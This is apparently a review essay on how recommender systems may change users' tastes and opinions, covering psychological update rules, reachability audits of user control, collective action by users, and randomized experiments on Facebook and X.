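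## Do the assumed rules of taste change agree with psychology?

Like Wei and colleagues, many modellers leave their rule of taste change untested. Most pick a rule that is easy to analyse, and their results depend heavily on it. Curmei and colleagues propose starting from experimental psychology instead. First, the modeller names a psychological effect and reviews the evidence for it. Second, the modeller writes the effect as a formula, and third, works out by proof or simulation what the formula predicts. Fourth, the modeller tests the predictions on data from a working recommender and revises the formula if they fail. Curmei and colleagues took the first three steps for three well-known effects but not the fourth, and they don't claim that their formulas would fit real data well.

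### Mere exposure

People tend to like things more after encountering them often, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Hundreds of studies support it, but many used stimuli without meaning, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them. *The mere exposure effect for consumer products* (Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield, 2013) reports a more relevant experiment, in which people saw invented but plausible products, such as a smoke filter. According to Curmei and colleagues, each extra showing raised a product's rated attractiveness by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the setting drew attention to the product's design. If music works the same way, background songs would change people's taste more than songs they listen to closely.

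As an update rule, the effect moves the preference vector a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the way to whatever the person sees:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \gamma\,(q_t - p_t)$$

As a rough calibration, if a rating of 4 is a neutral start and 7 is the strongest liking, a gain of 0.2 points is 7% of the remaining distance and a gain of 0.03 is 1%. The formula then predicts that gains shrink, so if the first showing adds 0.2 points, the tenth adds only about 0.11. But Hekkert and colleagues found that ratings rose in a straight line.

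Curmei and colleagues simulated the rule with $\gamma = 0.1$ and a recommender that estimates preferences from noisy ratings. When the recommender always showed the same item, or always showed the item with the highest estimated affinity, the person's preferences converged to a single item. With a softmax recommender, the preferences wandered through the whole range of items, because each item shown makes its neighbours the next favourites. Ratings stayed fairly constant while the content changed. The same patterns appeared when the recommender knew the true preferences, so estimation errors did not cause them.

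With random items, preferences ended up close to neutral because after 22 showings the original taste has a weight of only $0.9^{22}$, or about 10%, and the rest is an average of random items that mostly cancel out. Anyone's taste in films is unlikely to almost disappear after 22 random trailers, so a realistic $\gamma$ must be much smaller, or some part of taste must resist exposure.

### Operant conditioning

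Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat behaviour that brought a reward and avoid behaviour that brought a punishment. B. F. Skinner demonstrated it with rats that learned to press a button for food. The human evidence closest to recommendation comes from an experiment with two simulated online shops, where a significant fraction of participants followed incentives such as lower shipping costs. The experiment doesn't show how much incentives change liking. Operant conditioning describes behaviour, not preferences, so Curmei and colleagues have to assume that rewards change preferences too.

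In their formula, the reward is a pleasant surprise. If $s_t$ is the surprise, the update is

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \gamma\,|s_t|\,\big(\mathrm{sgn}(s_t)\,q_t - p_t\big)$$

Preferences move towards the item if it was better than expected and towards its opposite if it was worse. The larger the surprise, the larger the step. The expectation $\bar r_t$ is an average of the person's past ratings, with recent ones weighted most, and the surprise should be

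$$s_t = \arctan(r_t - \bar r_t)$$

The published formula has the difference reversed, as expectation minus reward ($\bar r_t - r_t$), which would make people turn away from content that exceeded their expectations. This must be a misprint, because the paper describes its simulations as starting with a person who expects nothing, likes the first item and is positively surprised. Learning theory also subtracts the expectation from the reward. For example, *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) uses a modified Rescorla–Wagner learning model, in which the error is a listener's rating of the music minus the rating they expected. The paper with the misprint also gives the range of the arctangent as −1 to 1, but the range is about −1.57 to 1.57.

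In the simulations, preferences oscillated. A greedy recommender finds an item the person likes, and pleasant surprises strengthen the liking until the person's expectations match their enjoyment. Then a slight disappointment starts a decline. The recommender keeps showing the item while the person's interest falls to nearly zero and their expectations drop, and eventually another item pleasantly surprises them.

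The decline is steep because, when a person already likes an item, the formula gives a disappointment more effect than an equally large pleasant surprise. Suppose items lie on a line, a person's liking for the item at 1 is 0.5, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. A surprise of 0.2 raises the liking by 0.1 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.01, while a surprise of −0.2 lowers it by 0.1 × 0.2 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.03. At a liking of 0.8, the disappointment has nine times the effect. Random noise in people's reactions therefore weakens strong preferences even if the content never gets worse. Curmei and colleagues found no report of such oscillations in the psychological literature. They suggest weakening the response to disappointment, or checking whether users of real recommenders behave this way.

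### Hedonic adaptation

After a change in happiness, people tend to return to their usual level, which is known as hedonic adaptation. In the studies that Curmei and colleagues cite, all on 100-point scales, happiness with a chosen sticker fell by 4.5 points over three days. Liking for images fell by 1.75 to 7.75 points over six ten-second showings, and liking for paintings by about 12 points over three showings of 15 seconds. Liking for a song fell by 15 points between its tenth second and the end of its first minute. The formula is a steady pull towards a fixed baseline $\bar p$:

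$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \gamma\,(\bar p - p_t)$$

In the formula, preferences converge to the baseline whatever the recommender shows. But the studies measured people tiring of a particular song or picture, and the formula has no term for the item, so a person already at their baseline could hear one song a thousand times without liking it any less.

These studies also seem to contradict the evidence for mere exposure, since they find that repetition lowers liking instead of raising it. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* suggests that the difference may come from when people give their ratings. Mere exposure studies usually ask for ratings after the repetition, while fatigue studies ask for them during it. People on a platform react while they watch but also come back the next day, so both patterns could occur.

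### One video under four rules

Eva likes cooking and mildly dislikes sports. Her preference vector is (−0.28, 0.96), with sports first, and the recommender shows her a sports video at (1, 0), which she rates −0.28. The table gives her new preferences under the three psychological rules and under biased assimilation, all with a step size of 0.1. For hedonic adaptation, her baseline is (−0.28, 0.5), so she currently likes cooking more than usual.

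| Rule | Sports | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Before the video | −0.28 | 0.96 |
| Mere exposure | −0.15 | 0.86 |
| Operant conditioning, if she rated recent videos 0.6 on average | −0.33 | 0.89 |
| Operant conditioning, if she rated recent videos −0.6 on average | −0.24 | 0.93 |
| Hedonic adaptation | −0.28 | 0.91 |
| Biased assimilation | −0.31 | 0.95 |

The four rules differ on whether Eva now likes sports more, less or just as much. Under operant conditioning, the change depends on what she watched before. If her recent videos averaged 0.6, her surprise is arctan(−0.88) = −0.72, and she moves 7.2% of the way towards the opposite of the video. If she watched the video many times, she would become a sports fan under mere exposure and come to strongly dislike sports under biased assimilation.

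If Eva had already liked sports, both of those rules would have moved her towards the video. A platform that shows people only what they already like therefore collects almost no data for telling the two rules apart. To distinguish them, it would have to show some people content they dislike.

In the cooking column, mere exposure lowers Eva's liking from 0.96 to 0.86 after one sports video, and would lower it to 0.33 after ten, although she has seen nothing about cooking. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023) object in *Ex2Vec* that someone can discover a new interest without losing an old one, and can like both the Beatles and the Rolling Stones.

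### Why the mixtures stay bounded

Curmei and colleagues prove that preferences stay within fixed limits under any mixture of their three rules, provided that the weights add up to at most 1. This holds because each update is a weighted average of the old preference vector, the item or its opposite, and the baseline. An average can't be further from neutral than the furthest thing averaged, so the vector stays within the region spanned by its starting point, the baseline, the items and their opposites. The published proof leaves out the baseline, but adding it repairs the argument. If the weights are large, surprises above 1 can push the vector outside this region, but only by a limited amount.

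This answers the objection to unbounded interest but, as in Chee and colleagues' model, still allows large changes. With weights of 0.1 for mere exposure and 0.01 for hedonic adaptation, repeatedly recommending an item moves a person's preferences 91% of the way from their baseline to that item. The proof also leaves out the normally distributed noise used in the simulations, and this noise makes preferences weakly degenerate under mere exposure.

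How preferences change depends heavily on the relative strength of the effects. In a simulation that combined mere exposure with operant conditioning, preferences wandered as they do under mere exposure alone. When Curmei and colleagues halved the strength of mere exposure, the oscillations returned. Nobody has measured these strengths for users of a real recommender.

### A recommender with momentum

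If people's tastes are fixed, a softmax recommender is the best possible compromise between engagement (the average rating) and diversity, measured as the entropy of the recommendations, which is highest when the system shows all items equally often. Curmei and colleagues show that this stops being true once tastes move. Their counterexample is a softmax recommender with momentum, which leaves out every item that doesn't lie in the direction in which the estimated preferences last moved:

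$$P(q_{t+1} = q) \propto \begin{cases} e^{\beta\, q \cdot \hat p_t} & \text{if } (\hat p_t - \hat p_{t-1}) \cdot q > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the estimate has just turned from 0° to 10°. Items at 40° and −20° are now equally far from it, and an ordinary softmax recommender would show them equally often. The momentum rule allows only items between 5° and 185°, so it excludes the item at −20°. It also excludes an item at 0°, which matched the person perfectly one step earlier. The next item probably turns the person further in the same direction, and under mere exposure they keep circling through the catalogue.

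In simulations with two dimensions and 1,000 items, this recommender did worse than the ordinary one when preferences were fixed, but with mere exposure it did better on both engagement and diversity. Engagement stays high because the person comes to like each new region as they enter it, and diversity is high because they pass through all of them. Someone who watches only cooking videos in January, only history in February and only football in March has the same entropy for the quarter as someone who watches an even mixture every day. Curmei and colleagues consider it arguably undesirable to produce diversity by deliberately changing the user. Neither metric would show that the user had been changed, but Dean and Morgenstern's measure, the closeness of current preferences to the original ones, would.

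### Consumption, boredom and chosen preferences

In all three formulas, a video changes a person's taste in the same way whether they watch it to the end or scroll past it, a simplification that Curmei and colleagues acknowledge. This difference affects how much a recommender can change people's preferences, as the comparison of headlines with clicked articles showed for Rossi and colleagues' model.

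None of the formulas includes boredom with a particular kind of content, although people reliably avoid monotony. In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, participants repeatedly chose between two options. One always gave the same sound or image, and the other drew from hundreds. Within a few tens of trials, participants avoided the monotonous option in about 80% of choices. Some simulators add a rule for boredom. In *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance*, simulated users' preferences move 20% of the way toward each item they react to positively, but the users become bored with a category once it accounts for five of their last ten clicks.

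Repetition doesn't bore everyone equally. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* showed two groups of about 40 people the same 50 comics from five series. One group saw the series in rotation, and the other saw ten comics from one series before moving to the next. On a 9-point scale, people who said they read comics less than daily rated every series higher in rotation, by 0.55 to 1.47 points. Daily readers rated every series higher in blocks, by 0.39 to 0.69 points. Mere exposure would explain the daily readers' ratings and boredom would explain the others', so one rule with one positive strength can't describe both groups. The subgroups had only 16 to 23 members each, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

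People may instead partly choose what to like. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) propose that people adopt worldviews, which then shape how they judge their experiences. A person choosing a new worldview weighs how good its consequences would look from both the new point of view and the present one. Carroll and colleagues adapted this theory for their simulated users, giving present preferences a weight of 0.9.

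Suppose a person likes only documentaries. Every feed contains comedies, but only a share $f$ contains a documentary. If she keeps her taste, her expected enjoyment is $f$. If she switches to liking only comedies, she always gets what she then wants, but this counts for only 0.1 because comedies are worth nothing by her present taste. So she switches if $f$ is below 0.1. This resembles "sour grapes", in which people stop wanting what they can't have.

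In the simulation, users expect future items in proportion to the cube of each item's share of their current feed, which exaggerates any imbalance. After a feed with 75% comedies and 25% documentaries, they expect 96% comedies and 4% documentaries. If that 4% is the chance of being offered a documentary, the person in the example gives up on documentaries. Under mere exposure, her taste would change because she had seen the comedies, regardless of what she expected. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by telling some people in advance that more documentaries are coming.

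Carroll and colleagues' simulated users were easy to steer. A recommender trained to maximize long-run engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that maximized immediate engagement. By the users' original preferences, the long-run recommender scored −0.08 and the other scored 1.99. Carroll and colleagues then trained the long-run recommender to also serve the original preferences and the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. It scored 5.28 on engagement and 6.21 by the original preferences. They state that they designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement, which need not be true on a real platform. Curmei and colleagues object that Carroll and colleagues don't discuss whether chosen preferences play any role in recommendation.

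### Rules fitted to real data

Some researchers have since fitted such rules to records of behaviour. Sguerra and colleagues at the music service Deezer studied how about 52,000 users listened to newly released songs over five months. They counted a song as consumed if the user heard more than 80% of it. Users consumed about 62% of songs at the first exposure. For songs that a user was exposed to 17 times or more, the share rose with repetition and then fell, in an inverted U. For songs with fewer exposures, it fell from the start.

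Part of this pattern comes from the method. Sguerra and colleagues grouped songs by the total number of times a user was exposed to them, and people tend to stop playing a song when they tire of it, so the grouping itself produces some decline near the end of each group. But laboratory studies also report an inverted U for some kinds of stimuli. Pfister and colleagues note that the mere exposure effect is reliable at about 10 presentations and can reverse at 30 or more.

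Sguerra and colleagues fitted a model in which each user has a separate distance to each song, so liking one song never weakens the liking for another. Every listen shortens the distance, and this effect fades over time as memories do. Interest is highest at a middle distance. If interest were $4d - d^2$ at distance $d$, for example, a new song at distance 3 would have an interest of 3. Repeated listens would raise interest to its peak of 4 at distance 2, then lower it back to 3 at distance 1. If the user then stopped playing the song, the distance would grow again and the song would recover its appeal.

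The model predicted whether a user would listen to a song at the next exposure with a balanced accuracy of 64%, compared with 50% for guessing and 60% for predicting that the user would do the same as last time. The gain is modest, and the test covers repeated listening to the same songs, so it provides little evidence about whether a person's wider taste in music has changed.

The evidence for reward learning concerns how much people post. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tested reward-learning models on more than one million social media posts. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* cites earlier research which found that people who received more likes on recent posts posted more the next day. This is operant conditioning in its original sense, a change in behaviour, and it doesn't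 show that the likes changed what these people enjoy.

*A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) models repeated choices between two options without assuming a specific formula for how past choices affect the next one. The probability of choosing the first option is $h(R)$, where $R$ is the share of past choices that went to that option, weighted by intensity, such as money spent or minutes watched. The paper estimates the function $h$ from the data, requiring only that it never decreases. The shape of $h$ would show whether choices reinforce themselves. If people who have chosen comedies 60% of the time choose one next with probability 0.7, the share of comedies tends to rise, whereas with probability 0.55 it tends to fall.

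Requiring that $h$ never decreases rules out boredom. The method also assumes that all users follow the same $h$, which can make fixed tastes look like reinforcement. Suppose half the users choose comedy 80% of the time, the other half choose it 20% of the time, and these rates never change. Users who have chosen many comedies will be more likely to choose comedy next, even though their past choices haven't changed their tastes. To tell reinforcement from lasting differences between people, a platform would have to randomize what people see first and compare their later choices.

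## How much control does a person keep over what is recommended?

All the results so far depend on assumptions about how people react to what they see. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) avoid these assumptions in *Recommendations and User Agency* by asking which items a person could be recommended if they changed their behaviour in any way the site allows. The answer depends only on the system and the person's record, so it is the same whether people come to like what they see, tire of it or ignore it.

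An item is reachable for a person if some allowed change to their ratings makes the system recommend it. The allowed changes depend on the site. Dean and colleagues consider one case where people can revise their old ratings, and another where the old ratings are fixed and people can only choose how to rate a new batch of items. The availability of a catalogue is the percentage of its items that at least one person can reach. A person's recourse is the percentage of the items new to them that they can reach.

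### Items that nobody can reach

Suppose a matrix factorization system shows each person the one unseen film with the highest affinity. A film is available if some preference vector ranks it first. The table gives the affinities of four people for four films, with two invented dimensions, comedy and history.

| Film | Item vector | Person at (1, 0) | Person at (0, 1) | Person at (−1, −1) | Person at (1, 1) |
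|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| History film | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Horror film | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Period comedy | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

The period comedy never comes first, even for the person at (1, 1), who likes both of its ingredients. No other preference vector would help, because the film's item vector is a weighted average of the other three:

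$$(0.3,\,0.3) = 0.433\,(1,0) + 0.433\,(0,1) + 0.133\,(-1,-1)$$

Its affinity for anyone is therefore the same weighted average of the other three affinities, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

Dean and colleagues prove that, in general, the available items are the corners of the convex hull of all the item vectors, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them. In this example, the hull is a triangle with the comedy, the history film and the horror film at its corners, and the period comedy lies inside. If the period comedy were at (0.6, 0.6), it would lie outside the triangle and come first for the person at (1, 1). In Dean and Morgenstern's model, every item vector has length one, so every distinct item is a corner and all of them are available.

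Three features of real systems make the rule less strict. If the system adds an adjustment for films that everyone rates highly, even a small one puts the period comedy first for people with weak preferences. If it shows two films at once, the person at (1, 0) sees the period comedy second. If it leaves out films a person has already seen, the period comedy moves up to first once that person has seen the comedy.

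### What a fixed history rules out

A person can't choose any preference vector they like, since the system computes it from their ratings. In the version that Dean and colleagues analyse, the vector is

$$p = v_0 + B\,a$$

where $a$ lists the ratings the person can still change, $v_0$ is the contribution of the fixed ratings, and the matrix $B$ depends on the item vectors of everything they have rated.

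Suppose Faye has rated an old comedy, at (1, 0), and an old history film, at (0, 1), on a scale from −2 to 2. With a standard penalty on large numbers, of weight 1, each entry of her vector is half the matching rating. If she gave the old comedy −2 and can't change that, her vector is $(-1, h/2)$, where $h$ is her rating of the old history film. The new history film comes first if $h$ is above 1, and the horror film does if $h$ is below 1. No value of $h$ puts the new comedy first, so her recourse is two films out of four.

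If her fixed rating of the old comedy is 2 instead, she has even less control. Her vector is $(1, h/2)$, so the new comedy has an affinity of 1. Whatever rating $h$ she gives the old history film, no other film overtakes the new comedy, and the new history film can at best tie with it.

If Faye could edit both ratings, she could reach all three available films. In general, a person can reach every available item if they can freely change as many ratings as the model has dimensions, provided that no rated item's vector is a linear combination of the others. This requires 512 editable ratings in a model with 512 dimensions, compared with 16 in a model with 16 dimensions.

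### An audit of film recommendations

Dean and colleagues trained models on about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. Checking availability exactly takes a lot of computation when the system shows several films at a time, so they instead tested whether each film ranks near the top for a person whose preference vector equals the film's item vector.

With 16 dimensions, about 60% of films passed for users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 dimensions, about 99% passed. The 60% is a minimum for the share of films available, because a film can fail the test and still be available. For example, a film at (0.9, 0.15) scores 0.83 for a person at (0.9, 0.15) and loses to the comedy, which scores 0.90, but it beats the comedy for a person at (1, 1). Films that failed had fewer ratings and lower average ratings. If the system never shows them, they will collect fewer ratings, which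 could make them even harder to reach.

Larger models make more films available, but users must do more to reach them. Among 100 randomly chosen users who could edit their whole history, those with long histories had the most recourse in large models. When users could only rate five new films, small models gave them more recourse, and people with longer histories tended to have less. Rating five random films gave users slightly more control than rating the five with the highest predicted ratings. These figures overstate real recourse, because the test covered only the 1,000 most-rated films and let users give fractional ratings.

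### When the recommender picks at random

Under a softmax recommender, every item has some chance of appearing, so the useful question is how far a person can raise that chance. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, a year before Curmei's work on psychological update rules, define the maximum reachability of item $i$ for user $u$ as

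$$\rho^*(u,i) = \max_{a}\; P(\text{the system shows } i \text{ to } u \text{ after ratings } a)$$

To find the maximum, one can minimize the negative logarithm of the probability. For a softmax recommender with parameter $\beta$, this is

$$\log \sum_j e^{\beta\,(s_j(a) - s_i(a))}$$

where $s_j(a)$ is the score of item $j$. If the scores are linear in the ratings, apart from a constant, this function is convex, meaning that it has no false low points where a search could get stuck. Standard software then finds the true optimum. For matrix factorization, this took just under a second per pair of user and film. A full audit of 6,040 users and 3,706 films would still take one machine about 225 days if it handled one pair at a time, so Curmei and colleagues sampled both.

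Two further measures compare the best case with the current one. Lift is the maximum reachability divided by the item's current probability. Rank gain is the number of places an item climbs in the person's list of scores.

The table applies the first of these to Faye. Her rating of the old comedy is fixed at 2, but she can change her rating of the old history film, which is currently 0.

| Film Faye wants | $\beta$ | Chance now | Best achievable chance | Lift |
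|---|---|---|---|---|
| History film | 2 | 9.7% | 41% | 4.2 |
| History film | 10 | 0.005% | 50% | about 11,000 |
| Period comedy | 2 | 17.6% | 19.5% | 1.1 |
| Period comedy | 10 | 0.09% | 1.0% | 11 |

The history film climbs from third place to a tie for first. With $\beta = 2$, the period comedy appears fairly often, but almost entirely because of the system's randomness, and Faye can hardly affect it. With $\beta = 10$, her lift for the same film is ten times as large, although her best chance has fallen to 1%. A high lift can therefore simply mean that the current chance is tiny.

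Curmei and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ grows, maximum reachability tends to 1 for items the person could bring to the top of a deterministic list, and to 0 for the others. The maximum reachability of Faye's history film approaches 50% because the best she can do is tie it for first place.

They also show that every item can be made reachable without reducing accuracy. The method adds one number to each item vector so that all the vectors have the same length, which makes every item a corner of the hull. In the four-film example, the extra numbers are 1 for the comedy and the history film, 0 for the horror film and 1.35 for the period comedy. Each person gets a 0 in the new position, so no prediction changes. A person who can move their vector to (0.3, 0.3, 1.35) then gets a score of 2 for the period comedy and 1.65 for its nearest rivals. But this requires at least three editable ratings,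 and the proof doesn't cover how accurate the predictions are after the person has moved.

### Results on films, music and news

Curmei and colleagues ran their audit on film ratings, music listening and news clicks. They compared matrix factorization with a neighbourhood model, which predicts a person's rating of an item from their ratings of similar items. On the film data, the sampled users could change 5, 10 or 20 ratings. When recommendations were more random, more films had a better chance of being recommended than they would under uniform random selection. When recommendations were less random, more films had a chance above 5%, and lift was higher.

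The neighbourhood model gave users less control on average. In this model, editing old ratings worked best. Rating the films next in line for recommendation had little effect, because those films resemble one another and their ratings affect only the recommendation of similar films.

Under matrix factorization, users could also in principle correct much of the bias towards films with high average ratings, but under the neighbourhood model they could correct almost none of it. The audit measured each film's availability as its average chance of being recommended across users. Under matrix factorization, the rank correlation between availability and average rating was 0.87, and it fell to 0.57 when each user did everything possible to get the film (an appendix gives 0.83 and 0.50). Under the neighbourhood model, it fell only from 0.95 to 0.94.

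### When other people's ratings change the feed

Both these papers cover a single round of changes by one person. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends reachability to several rounds and adds a measure of other people's influence.

Past reachability measures how likely an item would be to be recommended now if the person had rated their last $k$ items differently. Future reachability measures how likely the recommendation could become if the person chose their ratings of the next $k$ items the system shows. The two can differ. For example, someone's feed may contain only cat videos because they liked earlier ones, so different ratings in the past would have produced a more varied feed. But if they now start engaging with dog videos and the feed doesn't change, they lack control over what the system recommends.

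Stability is how well the first user's feed resists a second user who tries to disrupt it. Sharma and colleagues look for which ratings by the second user would change the first user's recommendation probabilities the most. The size of that change is the instability, which ranges from 0 to 1 in their experiments.

On film ratings, a horizon of five rounds gave people more reachability than one round, but it also gave others more influence over them. Reducing randomness by raising $\beta$ increased lift. At $\beta = 0.8$, most lifts were barely above 1 and the best were around 10, while at $\beta = 5$ many were around 1,000. Less randomness also made recommendations more stable on average. These results conflict with the paper's list of contributions, where the paper states that randomness helps stability, and with its conclusion, where it states that randomness helps reachability. Faye's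 example suggests that the lifts at high $\beta$ may be large because the current chance of most items becomes very small as $\beta$ rises.

Matrix factorization gave users more reachability but less stability than a recurrent network, a neural network that reads each person's and each film's ratings in order. Sharma and colleagues suggest this is because small changes in the data have little influence on large neural models. Their update method may also have contributed, since after each change they recomputed the affected vectors in matrix factorization but only fed the edited history to the recurrent network, without updating its weights.

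Some people have more influence over others' feeds. Under matrix factorization, the 30 most active users caused an average instability of 0.30 in other people's recommendations, compared with 0.19 for 30 moderately active users.

### Users who act together

Influencing other people's feeds can also help those people. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) models groups of users who deliberately engage with content they think the algorithm suppresses. In the paper's survey of 100 platform users, 32 had engaged with or avoided content to influence what others see.

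In the model, the recommender splits the table of ratings into separate patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. It keeps only the patterns stronger than a threshold, and a higher threshold means it can explore less. Suppose 160 readers each love one of 16 popular books, ten readers per book, and rate it 4. Five other readers like only the same niche book and also rate it 4. Each popular book's pattern has strength $4\sqrt{10} \approx 12.6$, and the niche book's has strength $4\sqrt{5} \approx 8.9$. With a threshold of 10, the system drops the niche pattern and shows the five readers popular books they don't like.

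Now suppose one fan of each popular book gives the niche book a 2. These 16 ratings raise the strength of the weakest pattern to 10.9, so the system keeps all the patterns and recommends the niche book to its five readers. The 16 fans still get their favourites, because they gave those books a 4. If they had rated the niche book above their favourites, the system would have recommended it to them too.

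Who is in the group matters as much as how much effort they make. If ten fans of the same popular book give the niche book a 2, the weakest pattern's strength falls to 7.6. The system then wrongly treats liking the niche book as liking that popular book, and recommends the popular book to the niche readers.

Fedorova and colleagues prove general conditions under which such a group helps the minority and leaves nobody worse off. Their procedure for choosing the rating requires knowledge of other users' preferences, which a real group would have to estimate. The platform also gains in the example, where total ratings rise from 660 to 692, so a platform whose advertising revenue depends on engagement has no reason to stop the protest.

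They tested the idea on a language model trained to recommend books using the reading histories of 85,238 Goodreads users. In the simulation, 80% of the readers of popular books added a niche book to their shelves. For one niche author, the share of interested test readers who got the right recommendation rose from 10% to 100%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But each of the ten niche authors had only 10 to 26 interested test readers, and few real movements could recruit 80% of mainstream readers.

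Related simulations do not establish how well a movement would do against opposition. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), fans promote a song by rearranging their playlists, and that song's recommendations change far more than any other song's. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) studies two groups that each pursue their own goal and finds that a group's size matters more than how similar its members are.

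### Effort, knowledge and the origin of wishes

An item counts as reachable no matter how hard it is to get. If Faye could edit both of her old ratings, 2 for the comedy and 0 for the history film, she would get the new history film by lowering the comedy's rating to just below 1 and raising the old history film's to just above 1. To get the horror film, she would have to lower the comedy's rating to about 0.4 and the old history film's to about −0.8. In both cases she would have to misreport her taste in comedy.

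Dean and colleagues measure effort by the size of such changes. They prove an upper limit on the average effort. This limit is higher for people whose preferences lie far from most items and for people whose editable ratings concern similar items. For films a person hasn't rated, they measure effort as the difference between the new rating and the predicted one, which assumes the prediction was right. They warn that if this measure of effort doesn't match real behaviour, an audit may give "an appearance of fairness without substance".

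People also have to know which ratings to change, but the calculation assumes a user who understands the model perfectly. Curmei and colleagues therefore call reachability necessary but not sufficient for real control. They suggest that a site could help with a sidebar that invites people to rate old items again. *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different test, which uses simulated users to measure how well a system responds to explicit guidance.

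The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users options for changing their recommendations. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options worked. TikTok's auditors said they lacked the evidence to show this for the whole audit period. Both sets of auditors overlooked how users experience the controls.

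Outsiders can rarely calculate reachability for a large platform. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that the code X released in 2025 leaves out the models that rank posts, which run as external services. Even with full access, examining a single scoring model may not show why an item is missing. In an example from *FunnelAudit* (2026), switching off one of the system's retrieval routes did not bring *Mary Poppins* into a user's top ten. The film appeared only when the auditors combined this with another change.

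Reachability also takes a person's wishes as given, although the system may have produced them. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a recommender can turn a viewer with no preference between nature and history into a history enthusiast. If that viewer can reach every history documentary, their control would be rated excellent in an audit. Using that control can also change a person's tastes. Someone who wants to steer the system by rating five new films has to watch them first, and under mere exposure each film would shift their taste towards films like it.

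## Have real users changed as the models predict?

A test of the models of preference change has to account for how people react to what they see, which an audit of reachability can ignore. It has to measure tastes or opinions directly, because clicks change whenever the recommender offers something different, even if tastes stay the same. It also has to assign recommendations at random, because people with strong views look for content that matches them, and last long enough for the predicted change to appear.

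How long an experiment must run to detect a change in opinion depends on how strongly each item affects people. In Rossi and colleagues' main example, ten articles bring a person's average opinion 97% of the way to its long-run value. If the article and the person's prejudice each had a hundredth of the weight, the same change would take about 1,200 articles, and an experiment with a few dozen would miss it.

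Changes in behaviour are easier to find than changes in taste. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social cause. The recommender learned from the behaviour the campaign produced, and users' engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The recommender's estimates can change like this even if users' tastes don't.

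*Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble* (Sukiennik, Li and Gao, 2024) examined how narrow feeds were on a short-video platform. The share of users in a filter bubble stayed largely constant over time, although the bubbles' depth changed. If every feed kept narrowing, as in Jiang and colleagues' simulations, that share should have grown, unless most users' feeds had already settled before the data began.

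### Less like-minded content on Facebook

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, run in cooperation with Meta during the 2020 US election. For three months, the treatment group's feed ranked posts lower if they came from friends, pages or groups that shared the user's political leaning.

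| Source of the posts people saw | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Same political leaning | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposite leaning | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Surveys after the election found no measurable effect on eight outcomes, including ideological extremity, belief in false claims and affective polarization (hostility towards the other party). Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each outcome. None of 272 subgroup tests was significant after correction for the number of tests.

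The prediction of Rossi and colleagues' model can be calculated from the table. If posts from the user's own side count as 1, posts from the other side as −1 and the rest as 0, the average position is 0.33 in the control feed and 0.08 in the treatment feed. With equal weights on the prejudice and the content, as in the main example, the long-run opinion changes by half the difference, or 0.12. If opinions have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the model's scale from −1 to 1, this is 0.25 standard deviations, about twice the largest effect consistent with the data.

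The experiment was long enough to detect such a change. The average control participant saw 267 posts a day. If 7% of those were political, the share for the median Facebook user, participants saw about 750 political posts before the first post-election survey. That many posts would produce 90% of the change even if the weights were a hundredth of those in the example, but only about 20% if they were a thousandth.

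In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the same election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change. Removing reshared posts also left political attitudes unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

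These experiments removed something from the feeds of people who had often used the platforms for years. In Rossi and colleagues' model, a user's prejudice would gradually pull their opinion back once the recommendations changed. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, preferences stay where the recommender left them. Removing an algorithm therefore can't show whether it had changed people.

### Switching X's algorithm on

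*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run without X's cooperation, on the effects of switching the algorithm on and off. In 2023 the researchers paid 4,965 US users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had used the chronological feed before, so the experiment could compare the two changes.

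Switching the recommendation algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important. Switching it off had no comparable effect, and neither change significantly affected partisanship or affective polarization.

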